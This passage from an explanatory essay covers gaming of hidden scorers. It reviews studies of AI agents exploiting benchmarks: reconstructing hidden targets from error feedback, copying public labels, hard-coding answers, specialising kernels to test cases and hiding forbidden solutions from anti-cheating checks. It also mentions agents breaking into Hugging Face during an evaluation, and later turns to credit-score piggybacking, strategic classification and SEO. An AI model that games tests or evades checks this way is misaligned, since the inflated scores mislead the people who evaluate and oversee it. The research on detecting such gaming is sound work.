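| Predicting the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder | Worked out the hidden targets from the errors returned | 1.000 | 0.165 for the best physics model | Reconstruction |
| Playing the dungeon game NetHack | Made its play more variable and kept resubmitting | 1,501 at best | 484 on average | Sampling gap |
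| Making a simulated two-legged robot walk | Tuned the robot to the one episode that the judge reused | 301.5 | About 12 on average over 100 episodes | Sampling gap |
| Synthesising a program | Put a forbidden kind of solution in a folder that the anti-cheating checks skipped | 0.980 | 0.121 for the best solution of the intended kind | Proxy gap |

In the fluid task, the judge returned the size of the error on each case. If an agent predicts 10 and learns that it is off by 3, the target must be 7 or 13, and a second guess shows which. The agent treated the errors as equations and solved for the targets over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a lookup table of those targets, which got full marks without modelling how fluids move.

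The NetHack agent needed no information about the hidden cases. It removed its program's fixed random seed after recognising that more variable play gave a better chance of one very high score. The difference between 1,501 and 484 does not measure luck alone, because the average covers all 311 submissions, including any early, weaker versions. The robot task gives a cleaner comparison because the same program was scored on the judge's single episode and on many others.

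The team describes these cases as diagnostics from development, not official results for any model, and revised or dropped the affected tasks. The cases show what agents can do with detailed feedback and a reused episode. They come from a deliberate search for faults, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same behaviour would occur in ordinary runs.

### What a verdict of right or wrong is worth

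Feedback can raise an agent's score even when it carries only one bit per attempt. Suppose an agent solves a kind of task on 20% of independent attempts. Its expected score is 20% if it submits once. If a grader tells it whether each attempt is right and lets it try again, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The agent has used more computing time but is no more skilled. On a multiple-choice question with four options, an agent that knows nothing about the subject can find the answer by elimination once the grader has rejected three options.

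Feedback can also help an agent do better work, and *EdgeBench* tried to separate this effect from the luck of repeated attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 had 12 hours per task in each of two conditions, across 17 tasks. In one, it worked continuously, keeping its files and everything it had learned. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the best separate attempts averaged 36.1.

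One 12-hour run by a GPT-5.5 agent shows how separate scores for parts of an answer can help produce such gains. The agent had to reproduce a published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. The judge's scores for each part showed that the agent's estimates of the black holes' speed and separation were holding back its total, so it concentrated on those. The total rose from 42.8 to 67.0, although only 27 of the 224 submissions improved the agent's best score by at least a tenth of a point.

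The 6.9-point difference between the two conditions is good evidence that luck over many tries does not explain the whole gain. The difference may still overstate the gain in skill, because the same hidden judge scored both conditions and an agent that works continuously has longer to adapt to that judge's particular cases. Measuring how much of the gain was adaptation would require a fresh test set.

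### When the answers are in the workspace

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) report far more exploitation in *Chasing the Public Score*, but their agents did not need to infer anything. Their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, adapts 34 Kaggle contests in which an agent edits code to train a model. The agent's workspace contains a public test set with the correct labels, while a second, private test set stays hidden. After each round, a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

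Chen and colleagues counted 403 of 1,326 runs (about 30%), across 13 agents, in which the agent used the public labels as a shortcut. In their conclusion they give the total as 462, without explaining the difference. They used GPT-5.4 to make the final decision on each suspicious round. In a check, its decisions matched human judgements 92% of the time, but it missed 15 cases of exploitation and wrongly flagged two, so the count is probably somewhat low.

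The most common methods were copying the public labels into the submission and training on them, which produced sampling gaps between public and private scores. On a task to locate characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the labels and scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private one. In a smaller pilot study on census data, all ten runs reached 100% on the public set but averaged about 81% on the private set.

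Agents that did better on the private tests also tended to exploit the public ones more. The rank correlation across the 13 agents was 0.77 after five rounds. With so few agents, many of them closely related, this is only suggestive.

Exploitation depended heavily on wording. Chen and colleagues ran each of four agents once on each of three tasks for every version of the instructions. All 12 runs were exploitative with the default instructions, nine when the instructions described the labels as part of a held-out test set, and one when they explicitly forbade using the labels for training, tuning or prediction. Gentler user messages also delayed exploitation, from round 4 to round 20 on average, although the most abusive messages produced less early exploitation than merely insistent ones.

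*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real users' data that distinguishes memorising from skill. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each had three runs to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran appear in a speech-recognition transcript. After every change, the agent received an error score from a fixed evaluation program and failure reports that included the expected answers.

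All six runs arrived at the same general method. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average error of 0.078. Codex continued for 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.007, largely by writing the answers for individual recordings into its program. Its programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the answer key, which had an error of 0.008 because two of its entries were inconsistent.

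For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out test set, told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. The agents stopped memorising answers, but because all four changes were made at once, it is impossible to say which was responsible. On the held-out recordings, Codex's programs identified and divided the verses more accurately than Claude Code's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. An agent that memorises answers may therefore also have a good general method, but its inflated score doesn't show whether it does.

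### Selection without an instruction to cheat

Some programs become specialised to a test because the search keeps whatever scores best. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied this in GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each proposed changes to a kernel over 10 to 15 rounds. After every round, the model received the kernel's speed on a few test configurations, such as particular problem sizes, and whether its output was correct. The search kept a new kernel only if it beat the old one. Gallego measured speed on another configuration once, at the end.

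The models could read the held-out configuration's settings, because a kernel needs them to run, but never saw the final measurement. In 53 cases, the search made a kernel at least 5% faster on the tested configurations. In 16 of these (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Two of the 16 were harmless, since the hardware was already running at its limit. The other 14 involved some kind of specialisation to the tested configurations.

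On a cryptographic task where every tested configuration had a setting called d equal to 2, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast route for that value and left a slow general one for the rest. Its kernel was eight times as fast as the original on the test configurations but 10% slower on the held-out one, where d was 3. The model's explanation referred to d = 2 as "the benchmark case", so the specialisation was evidently deliberate.

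On another task, the same model rewrote a shared piece of code and doubled the kernel's speed in the tested mode. The held-out mode used that code five times as often, which overloaded the processor's fast memory and cut the speed in that mode to about a third of the original. The kernel contained no special code path for the tested mode, and the model never mentioned the held-out mode in ten rounds of reasoning, so selection on the measured speed is enough to explain the result.

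These failures resemble a sampling gap with a test set of about three cases, although Gallego chose the held-out configurations to be different instead of drawing them at random. Gallego calculates that a ten-round search would need about 530 configurations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that its score was inflated by no more than a tenth of the possible range, provided the search revealed only whether each kernel had won. If the model received precise speeds for three configurations each round, it would need about 67,000.

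The 30% figure also leaves out four kernels that passed the final check because the models had written code specifically for the held-out configuration, which the instructions for three tasks had accidentally named. When Gallego removed that detail from the instructions and repeated the searches, the models no longer wrote such code. In one case, the held-out speed fell from 2.3 times the original to 0.7 times.

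All the results come from one type of chip, with one search for each combination of model and task, though Gallego repeated three of the searches. One harmless failure recurred, and so did the slowdown when d was 3, but through a different special route. The doubled speed in the other example did not recur. The shortcut an agent finds therefore depends partly on chance.

A search can also exploit faults in the scorer. In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), an agent submits programs to an isolated evaluator and receives a score after each one. The team found that several evaluators from earlier research gave high scores to programs that did not solve the intended problem. On a signal-processing task, they compared five search systems before and after correcting the evaluator.

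| System | Score with the original evaluator | Score with the corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 0.926 | 0.795 |
| CORAL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.817 | 0.764 |
| EvoX | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.642 | 0.729 |

The systems' order barely changed, but AgentDiscover's lead over the next system shrank from 0.103 to 0.016. New test cases would not have fixed the original evaluator, so this is a proxy gap. The size of the inflation is uncertain because the two columns come from separate searches, with one run per entry. OpenEvolve scored higher after the correction, which suggests that scores vary a good deal between runs.

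### Where the shortcuts come from

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting such cases by five sources of exposure. It defines an exposure as any unintended access to something that can raise the score.

| Source of exposure | What the agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A published solution | An agent submitted a well-known optimal sorting method instead of searching for one |
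| Hidden state | Files meant to be out of reach | Hidden tests and the corrected code were readable in a software-repair task |
| Generation mechanism | A regularity in how the test was made | Variables in a causal puzzle appeared in causal order, and using the order raised a score from 0.018 to 0.639 |
| Interaction feedback | Replies that reveal the target | The agent in *EdgeBench* reconstructed hidden fluid measurements |
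| Evaluation pipeline | A fault in the scoring | A benchmark called WildClawBench gave full marks to an empty submission |

Only interaction feedback depends on querying the scorer. The other routes can work on the first attempt, so limiting queries would not block them. New tasks might not help either, because an agent that looks up published solutions will still succeed if the solutions to the new tasks are also published.

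An exposure does not always invalidate a score. Shao and colleagues require three links: the set-up exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the resulting score overstates the intended ability. If an agent opens a file of hidden answers but does not use them, its score still reflects its own work. Conversely, the empty submission received a misleading score although the agent had followed no strategy. Where a fair comparison exists, they measure the inflation as

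inflation = score with the shortcut − score without it.

In five cases with such a comparison, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on scales from 0 to 1. Two came from *EdgeBench*, and one was a puzzle the researchers built to test their method.

Shao and colleagues also used a language model to examine 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. It found misleading scores in 331 of 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, mostly because agents had found the source paper and copied its solution. On AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, 24 of 36 records had problems supported by evidence. The rate was below 22% in every other group, and five groups had none. Compared with human verdicts on 53 Frontier Science records, the model missed nine of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two runs.

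None of the problems found in the 2,385 records came from interaction feedback. This is only weak evidence that agents rarely reconstruct answers from scores, because some of the benchmarks gave them little opportunity to do so. SWE-bench, for example, scores only the final version of a software repair.

### Telling intent from selection

The evidence for deliberate exploitation is strongest where an agent had to plan several steps that served no other purpose. Changing the label of one uncertain case at a time and collecting 400 sets of errors to build a lookup table are both hard to explain as ordinary research. Keeping the best of many random seeds is more ambiguous, since human researchers do it too. The kernel that became slower in an untested mode can be explained without any intent to exploit the scorer. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by score alone, so they have to read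 the agent's code and reasoning.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

The distinction affects which remedies can work. An instruction can deter deliberate cheating, as it did in all but one of the 12 runs by Chen and colleagues, but it cannot remove the luck from a best-of-many score. An instruction can also be sidestepped if it is too narrow. The rules of Gallego's cryptographic task prohibited writing particular settings into the kernel as constants. The winning kernel stayed within them by reading the setting when it ran and switching to its special route if the value was 2. Chen and colleagues' instruction was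 harder to sidestep because it ruled out every use of the labels.

No study here measures how often agents exploit hidden scorers in normal use. Wen and colleagues describe their agents' behaviour but do not count the runs in which it occurred. The *EdgeBench* cases come from stress tests, and for five of their groups, Shao and colleagues selected records that already looked suspicious. Gallego's 30% is a share of successful searches on one kind of programming task. AgentPressureBench has the clearest denominator, but its agents could read the labels and faced a user who kept demanding a higher score, so its rate of 30% does not apply to an agent that sees only scores and faces no such pressure. To estimate the rate in normal use, researchers would need a representative sample of runs with hidden answers and a fresh test set for each run.

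## Credit scoring, where the formula is secret and feedback is slow

An American who wants a higher credit score faces a hidden scoring function, much like an AI agent with a hidden grader, but gets far fewer tries. Lenders generally send the credit bureaus new information about once a month, and to change that information a borrower has to take on debt, repay it or wait.

### What borrowers can learn about their score

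A formula computes the score from a person's credit record, a file of lenders' reports on that person's accounts. FICO publishes rough weights for payment history and four other categories: amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and the mix of credit types (10%). It does not publish the individual variables, the points each one earns or how they combine.

A model built by staff at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, gives a better idea of what such a formula looks like. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes how the staff imitated the industry's methods, using about 300,000 records from the credit bureau TransUnion. They started with 312 variables, such as the age of a person's oldest account, and kept those that best separated good borrowers from bad ones, who fell at least 90 days behind on an account during the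 next 18 months. The model has one formula for people with no more than two accounts, another for people with serious problems on their record and a third for everyone else. It ranks people from 0 to 100, so a score of 25 means that a quarter of people score the same or lower.

The model divides each variable into ranges, so a change within one range has no effect on the score, while a slightly larger change that crosses into the next range can move it noticeably. Opening a third account switches the borrower to a different formula. Several entries usually change in the same month, so it is hard to tell which of them moved the score.

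Borrowers can also check their own scores without lowering them. Some websites and card companies offer simulators that estimate the effect of a step such as paying off a card. Using a simulator is close to querying the scoring function without having to take the step first, but simulators cover only a short list of actions, and the estimate may come from a different version of the score than the one a lender uses.

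Applicants also learn from a refusal. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons for turning an applicant down, and to disclose the credit score if they used one. The government's 2011 model form has spaces for the score, its date, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score, plus recent credit inquiries if they were also a key factor. It does not give the points lost to each factor or the smallest change that would have led to approval.

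### Renting another person's credit history

A credit card holder can add someone to the account as an "authorised user", who may spend on the card but does not owe the debt. Since 1975, federal rules have required lenders to report these accounts when the user is the holder's spouse, and to consider them when that spouse applies for credit. Regulators wanted to help married women whose joint accounts appeared only in their husbands' names.

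Card companies generally reported all authorised users without saying which were spouses, so scoring firms could not tell spouses from other users. FICO traditionally gave authorised-user accounts the same weight as a person's own. The account's full history appeared on the new user's record, including the years before that person joined.

From 2007, companies sold access to good credit histories. A customer paid a fee, part of which went to a stranger who added the customer to a credit card account in good standing. The customer received neither a card nor the account number, so they could not spend from the account. The practice became known as piggybacking.

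Avery and colleagues added an imaginary account to each of 232,467 real credit records to estimate how much this could raise a score. The account was 16 years old and had a limit of 15,000 dollars, a balance of one dollar and no late payments. They then recalculated everyone's score with the Federal Reserve model.

| Group | Average score before | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten accounts | 53.7 | 3.5 |
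| Two or fewer accounts | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 |

The average gain across all records was 6.9 points. It was largest for people with short or sparse records, because the formula had little other data to use. More than a quarter of the 56,000 subprime borrowers, those whose scores mark them as high risks, moved up to the next category, "near-prime", but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent missed payments did.

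These figures measure potential damage, because the credit bureaus' data do not show who has paid to join an account. Avery and colleagues chose an unusually good account to estimate the largest plausible benefit, and they had no access to a commercial formula. They also did not track whether these companies' real customers repaid.

The obvious defence is to ignore authorised-user accounts, as VantageScore, a competitor of FICO, does. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt the Federal Reserve model without them, its result on a common measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones fell only from 57.1 to 57.0 out of 100.

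The loss of accuracy was generally larger for people with few accounts or short histories. More than a third of the people in the sample were authorised users, and for many of them the account was accurate evidence about their finances. Those with at most two accounts of their own lost an average of 5.2 points when the model ignored the authorised-user account. FICO revised its formula to give these accounts less weight instead of ignoring them, an option that Avery and colleagues did not test.

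Keeping the formula secret offered little protection against piggybacking, because the sellers only had to know that authorised-user accounts counted and that an old account with a good payment record helped.

### Better scores and better borrowers

An entry on a credit record can mean different things depending on how it got there. A student listed on a parent's card may have someone who would help with a missed payment, so the entry can reasonably count in the student's favour. Buying the same entry from a stranger doesn't make a customer any more likely to repay.

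| Change | Likely effect on the score | Effect on the chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Paying every bill on time | Raises it gradually | Avoids the missed payments that the score is meant to predict |
| Paying off card debt for good | Raises it | Leaves more money for other payments |
| Paying down a card just before the lender reports the balance, then borrowing again | Raises it temporarily | None |
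| Paying to join a stranger's account | Can raise it immediately | None |

Only the last two changes widen the proxy gap. They are examples of causal Goodhart, because an old account or a low balance is a sign of a reliable borrower but does not make a borrower reliable. A lender cannot simply stop rewarding low balances, because many borrowers keep them low by managing money well.

### When lenders optimise for the score

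Lenders can also exploit a credit score. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders increasingly sold their mortgages to investors, a practice called securitisation. Investors saw "hard" information, such as the borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but could not verify "soft" information, such as a loan officer's impression that an applicant was about to lose their job.

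Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score, and ten of them will default at a cost of 50,000 dollars each. Interviewing all 100 would identify those ten and cost 500 dollars per applicant, or 50,000 dollars in total. A lender that keeps its loans would avoid 500,000 dollars in losses by interviewing the applicants. A lender that sells 95% of its loans would avoid only 25,000 dollars in losses, which is less than the interviews cost. Investors will not pay more for carefully screened loans if they cannot check the screening.

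Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, tested this idea on subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% to almost 85% over the period. FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had stopped using much of their other information.

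Rajan and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of default to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was lower. The model predicted too few defaults among loans issued from 2001 onwards, and the error grew as securitisation increased. The error was largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, whom a careful loan officer would have examined most closely. The average FICO score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 to 636 over the whole period, even though borrowers with any given score were becoming riskier.

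Falling house prices could explain some of the extra defaults, but the model also predicted too few defaults for loans issued from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. About half of its error remained in a stricter test that accounted for house prices and refitted the model over time. Rajan and colleagues also fitted a model to some of the early loans and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000. Its average error was close to zero, so the method alone does not produce the failure.

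Seru, Rajan and Vig did not know how much each lender securitised, so they relied on trends across the whole market. Lenders may also have relied more on credit scores because the scores had become more informative, but that would not explain why defaults became harder to predict. In a later version of the work (2015), they found that a loan's interest rate also became a worse guide to default as securitisation increased.

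Economists call this kind of failure a Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can break down when people's incentives change. As with piggybacking, nobody had to discover the FICO formula, because lenders only had to know which numbers investors would look at.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study these problems under the name strategic classification. In the standard version, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, a lender chooses a rule for approving applicants, and the applicants then decide whether to change their features to satisfy it. An applicant with a feature x picks the new value u that maximises

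f(u) − c(x, u),

where f(u) is 1 for approval and −1 for refusal, and c(x, u) is the cost of changing x to u. Turning a refusal into an approval is worth 2, so an applicant will pay anything up to that.

In a simple example, each applicant has a single feature, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100. Only applicants who start at 50 or above will repay. Each additional point costs 0.2, so an applicant will buy up to ten. Buying points does not change whether anyone repays.

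If the lender announces a threshold of 50, everyone between 40 and 50 moves up to 50 and gets a loan, so the lender wrongly approves 10% of all applicants. If it announces a threshold of 60 instead, applicants between 50 and 60 move up to 60 and get loans, while those below 50 cannot afford to. The lender now makes no mistakes, but a good borrower who starts at 55 has to pay for five points just to get past the threshold.

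A rule of this second kind is "strategy-robust", because it leads to good decisions after people have responded to it. The calculation assumes that applicants know the rule.

### The price of opacity

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) ask what happens if the lender uses such a rule but keeps it secret. Applicants guess the rule from examples, perhaps by comparing notes with friends who have applied. The "price of opacity" is the resulting change in the lender's error rate:

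price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the same rule published.

A positive price means secrecy harms the lender. In the one-feature example, the price depends on both the lender's threshold and the applicants' guess.

| Lender's threshold | Applicants' guess | Errors if published | Errors if hidden | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 0% | 10% | +10 points |
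| 60 | 63 | 0% | 3% | +3 points |
| 50 | 47 | 10% | 0% | −10 points |
| 50 | 53 | 10% | 7% | −3 points |

In the first row, applicants between 47 and 57 move up to 57, and the lender refuses them all. Those between 57 and 60 think they already qualify, so they don't move and are refused too. The lender therefore loses every good borrower who started between 50 and 60. A guess of 59.9 would do just as much damage, because almost everyone who moved would stop slightly short of the threshold.

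Guessing too high does less harm. If applicants think the threshold is 63, those between 50 and 53 give up because it seems out of reach, but the others raise their scores enough to qualify. Applicants who start between 60 and 63 put effort into gaining points they do not need.

The results reverse when the lender has set its threshold at 50, with no allowance for manipulation. Publishing that rule lets in bad borrowers because they know exactly how far to raise their scores. If the rule is secret, those who guess too low fall short, and the lender correctly refuses them.

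Ghalme and colleagues prove that, for a given rule, secrecy can only turn approvals into refusals. The price of opacity is therefore the share of applicants who lose a loan that they would have repaid, minus the share who lose one that they would not have repaid. The second group consists of people whom the published rule wrongly approves, so it cannot be larger than the published rule's error rate. It follows that the price must be positive whenever

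share of applicants whose result changes > 2 × error rate of the published rule.

The condition holds in the first row of the table, where 10% of results change and the published rule makes no errors. It fails in the third row, where the same share of results changes but the published rule has a 10% error rate. The condition is sufficient for a positive price but not always necessary.

Secrecy can still raise the error rate substantially when applicants know the rule quite well. Ghalme and colleagues simulated applicants with one feature, each of whom estimated the threshold from a set of examples. With only a few examples, secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points. The increase levelled off at about 30 points with around 100 examples, although the applicants' estimates were by then very accurate. Many applicants had moved to just beside the threshold, where a tiny error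 in their estimate could change the decision.

### The experiment on loan applications

Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online platform where individuals lend to one another. They chose six features that borrowers could plausibly change, including available credit, card use and the number of credit inquiries. They then trained a strategy-robust rule and simulated how applicants would respond to it.

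An ordinary classifier got 84% of cases right on applicants who changed nothing, and the rule was about as accurate when the simulated applicants knew it. Secrecy reduced accuracy by about nine percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few examples. The loss was still about four points when each had seen 4,096, far more than any real borrower would see.

Secrecy also hurt applicants with less information. When applicants had very few examples to learn from, about half of the good ones who would have been approved under the published rule were refused under the hidden one. Ghalme and colleagues describe one user, in a simulation using Prosper's social network, who would have qualified without changing anything. Most of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan.

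The experiment is weaker evidence about real lending than the data might suggest. No borrower changed anything, because the responses came from the model. The "correct" decisions came from Prosper's own risk grades, so the nine-point loss measures reduced agreement with another score and doesn't directly measure repayment. The main simulations also assume that applicants move only as far as they think necessary. Someone unsure of a threshold might well aim higher, which would reduce the damage from guessing slightly too low.

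### Hiding a rule that changes over time

Lenders revise their rules, and applicants may know the old rule but not the new one. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who judges one applicant at a time and can change the rule after each. If the rule is secret, applicants respond to a weighted average of earlier rules. The most recent of these has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1.

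Hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ = 0.9. Applicants with long memories keep responding to rules the lender has already dropped, so a correction takes a long time to change their behaviour.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the lender to learn from its mistakes. An applicant who knows the rule and cannot satisfy it has no reason to change their features, so the lender sees the real ones. An applicant who is guessing may change them and still be refused. The lender then sees only the altered features, which many different sets of real features could have produced. In some cases, the number of mistakes the lender makes grows in proportion to the number of those sets.

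These worst-case results apply to lenders that choose their rules without any randomness, and they assume that a perfect rule exists. A lender that already knew this rule could keep it secret and still make no mistakes, so the extra mistakes from secrecy occur while the lender is still searching for a good rule. In the model, the lender also learns whether each applicant would have repaid, whereas a real lender never finds this out about applicants it refuses.

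*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) considers a lender that draws each rule at random from a set of candidates. If applicants know only the probabilities when they respond, the total number of extra mistakes the lender makes, compared with the best fixed rule, can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. If the lender draws the rule first and shows it to the applicant, extra mistakes become rarer over time. For a sequence of applicants fixed in advance, the upper bound on the average number of extra mistakes per applicant falls about tenfold when the number of applicants rises a thousandfold.

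### The case for secrecy

The results on the price of opacity compare publishing a rule with hiding the same rule. But a lender that wants secrecy could choose a different rule, designed for applicants who can't see it. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender can learn such a rule if it can predict how people will respond to secrecy, though they consider this unrealistic. If a lender could do this, the best hidden rule might be more accurate than the best published one.

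Many credit models also resemble the threshold of 50 more than that of 60. The Federal Reserve staff followed industry practice and fitted their model to past records without calculating how borrowers might respond to it. Publishing such a formula would show people the easiest way to raise their scores, and the example suggests that the lender could lose as a result. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price of opacity in a simulation with two overlapping groups of applicants, and it stayed negative as the applicants learned more about the rule.

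Uncertainty can discourage manipulation by reducing the reward for each extra point. In the one-feature example, the lender could approve nobody below 45 and everybody above 55, and raise the chance of approval by ten percentage points for each point in between. An extra point would then be worth at most 0.2, equal to its cost, so nobody would gain by adding one. The lender would decide wrongly in about 2.5% of cases, compared with 10% under a published threshold of 50. A published threshold of 60 would lead to even fewer errors, but only by making some good borrowers incur the cost of extra points to qualify.

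In this example, the lender publishes the probabilities and leaves only the outcome uncertain, so the example supports randomness more than secrecy. Ahmadi and colleagues summarise earlier work by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg as showing that random decisions and noisy measurements of a single feature can improve accuracy. Ahmadi and colleagues' own results for changing rules suggest the opposite once the lender has drawn a rule, so the benefit of randomness depends on when applicants learn which rule was drawn.

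Partial secrecy may also lead borrowers to make more useful changes. A borrower who knows only that payment history matters most can respond by paying on time, whereas one who knows the exact balance at which the score changes can time a payment to cross that threshold and borrow again the following week. This argument is plausible, but the simulations and theorems above don't test it because they assume that changing a feature never affects repayment.

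The case for secrecy is strongest when a lender uses an ordinary predictive model and manipulation would be easy for anyone who knew the formula. It is weaker when the lender has already raised its threshold to allow for manipulation, or when good applicants need to know how to qualify. Secrecy also does little against tricks such as piggybacking, which people can learn without seeing the formula.

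### A field experiment in Kenya

A lender can also try to design a rule that still works after people learn it. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight developed a method for this in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and tested it in a field experiment in Kenya. They estimated how hard it was for people to change different kinds of behaviour, then accounted for that difficulty when they fitted the decision rule.

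A lender might predict repayment from how people use their phones. Applicants can easily send more text messages, but receiving more requires other people's cooperation. If both predict repayment equally well in past data, an ordinary model might give them equal weight. A model that accounts for manipulation would rely more on incoming messages because they are harder to fake.

The experiment used a smartphone app and paid people according to what an algorithm inferred from their behaviour. When the rules were disclosed, strategy-robust rules outperformed rules from standard machine learning. This is stronger evidence about human behaviour than the Prosper simulation, because real people could change how they used their phones. But the experiment involved no loans, so it did not test whether a strategy-robust rule would predict repayment better.

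### What slows optimisation here

A credit record belongs to a legal person, and inventing another person to test the formula would be fraud. A borrower therefore cannot submit 1,000 random records and combine the results in a majority vote. A borrower who changed one variable a month would need 26 years to try all 312 variables available to the Federal Reserve staff, and often can't change one without changing another.

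People can get around part of this limit by sharing information. A borrower who learns a useful trick can tell millions of others, and a company that sells piggybacking can learn from all its customers. In Germany, a campaign called OpenSCHUFA collected people's records to try to reverse-engineer the country's main credit score. Such a project can gather hundreds of records in the time a single borrower needs to make one change. Lenders are in an even better position, since they see the scores and records of all their applicants.

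The money and time that some changes require are a more lasting obstacle. Paying down a large debt takes money that most borrowers do not have to spare, and a long credit history takes years to build. Piggybacking threatened the score because it removed this obstacle by letting someone buy 16 years of history.

Lenders eventually find out whether people repaid, so unlike most benchmark owners, they can check directly whether their scores measure what they are meant to. If a group of borrowers has good scores but defaults unusually often, the lender can look for the reason and change the formula. In 2007, the credit rating agency Fitch examined mortgages that had defaulted despite high FICO scores and found authorised-user accounts on some of the borrowers' records.

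Lenders can test a credit score only on people who received credit. A full test of a FICO score takes two years, because the score estimates the risk of trouble repaying over that period. For a mortgage issued in the summer of 2005, the lender had the full result in the summer of 2007. By then, an index tied to the highest-rated subprime mortgage securities had begun an eight-month fall of about 45%.

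## Search ranking, where the formula is secret and feedback is free

A website owner who wants to rank higher on Google can edit a page and check its position as often as they like. The check is free, and rivals can look up the same page, whereas a borrower sees only their own credit score. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the business of changing pages so that they rank higher. Thousands of practitioners use forums, conferences and agencies with many clients to pool what they learn about the same hidden formula.

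### What a page of results gives away

A list of 20 results contains 190 pairs of pages and shows which page in each pair ranks higher. Anyone can read the pages, so an observer can compare higher-ranked pages with lower-ranked ones without editing anything. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, collected the top 20 results for 7,392 product searches. Running those searches once on one search engine yields about 1.4 million pairs.

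An observer could fit an imitation ranker to such pairs, much as Tramèr and colleagues copied prediction models, but the copy would lack the information outsiders can't see. Google's ranking draws on records of user behaviour and has several layers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), the top-level signals combine other, "raw" signals.

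Bevendorff and colleagues measured visible features of each page, such as text length, and averaged them at each rank from 1 to 20. Most of the averages followed rank closely. For text length the correlation was −0.98, meaning that pages nearer the top were longer on average. But the features could not predict an individual page's rank. Averaging over a huge number of pages had removed most of the variation between them. An outsider can therefore learn what top pages have in common much more easily than what put a particular page there.

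### How a ranking experiment works

To find out what causes a higher rank, a site owner has to change something. Suppose a shop wants to know whether longer titles help. It picks 100 of its 200 product pages at random, lengthens their titles and leaves the others alone. Both groups start at an average position of 14. Four weeks later, the changed pages average 11 and the unchanged ones 12.5. The changed pages rose three places, but the unchanged ones also rose 1.5, so the best estimate of the effect of longer titles is 1.5 places.

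The shop needs the comparison group because several other things move rankings:

- **Delay.** A change can take months to show up, so a four-week test may miss part of the effect.
- **Rivals.** A position is relative, and a page can rise because a competitor's page got worse.
- **Updates to the rule.** Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranker in the 13 months that Bevendorff and colleagues studied.
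- **Personalisation.** Results depend on who is searching and where. Bevendorff and colleagues received some German pages although they had searched in English.

Random assignment helps control for the effects of rivals and updates as long as they affect both groups alike. It would not help if Google changed how it treats long titles during the test.

Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. If a typical page moves by six places in a month for unrelated reasons, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 6 × √(2/100), or about 0.85 places. The estimate of 1.5 is then 1.8 standard errors from zero, slightly below the usual threshold of about two. With 400 pages in each group, the standard error would halve. A large retailer has enough pages to run such a test, but a bakery with five has to rely on other people's results.

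Relying on other people's results is risky too. If 20 site owners each test a useless change, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking luck for success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them reports a success. On forums where people mostly report successes, some of the advice will therefore be based on luck.

### Copying the winner

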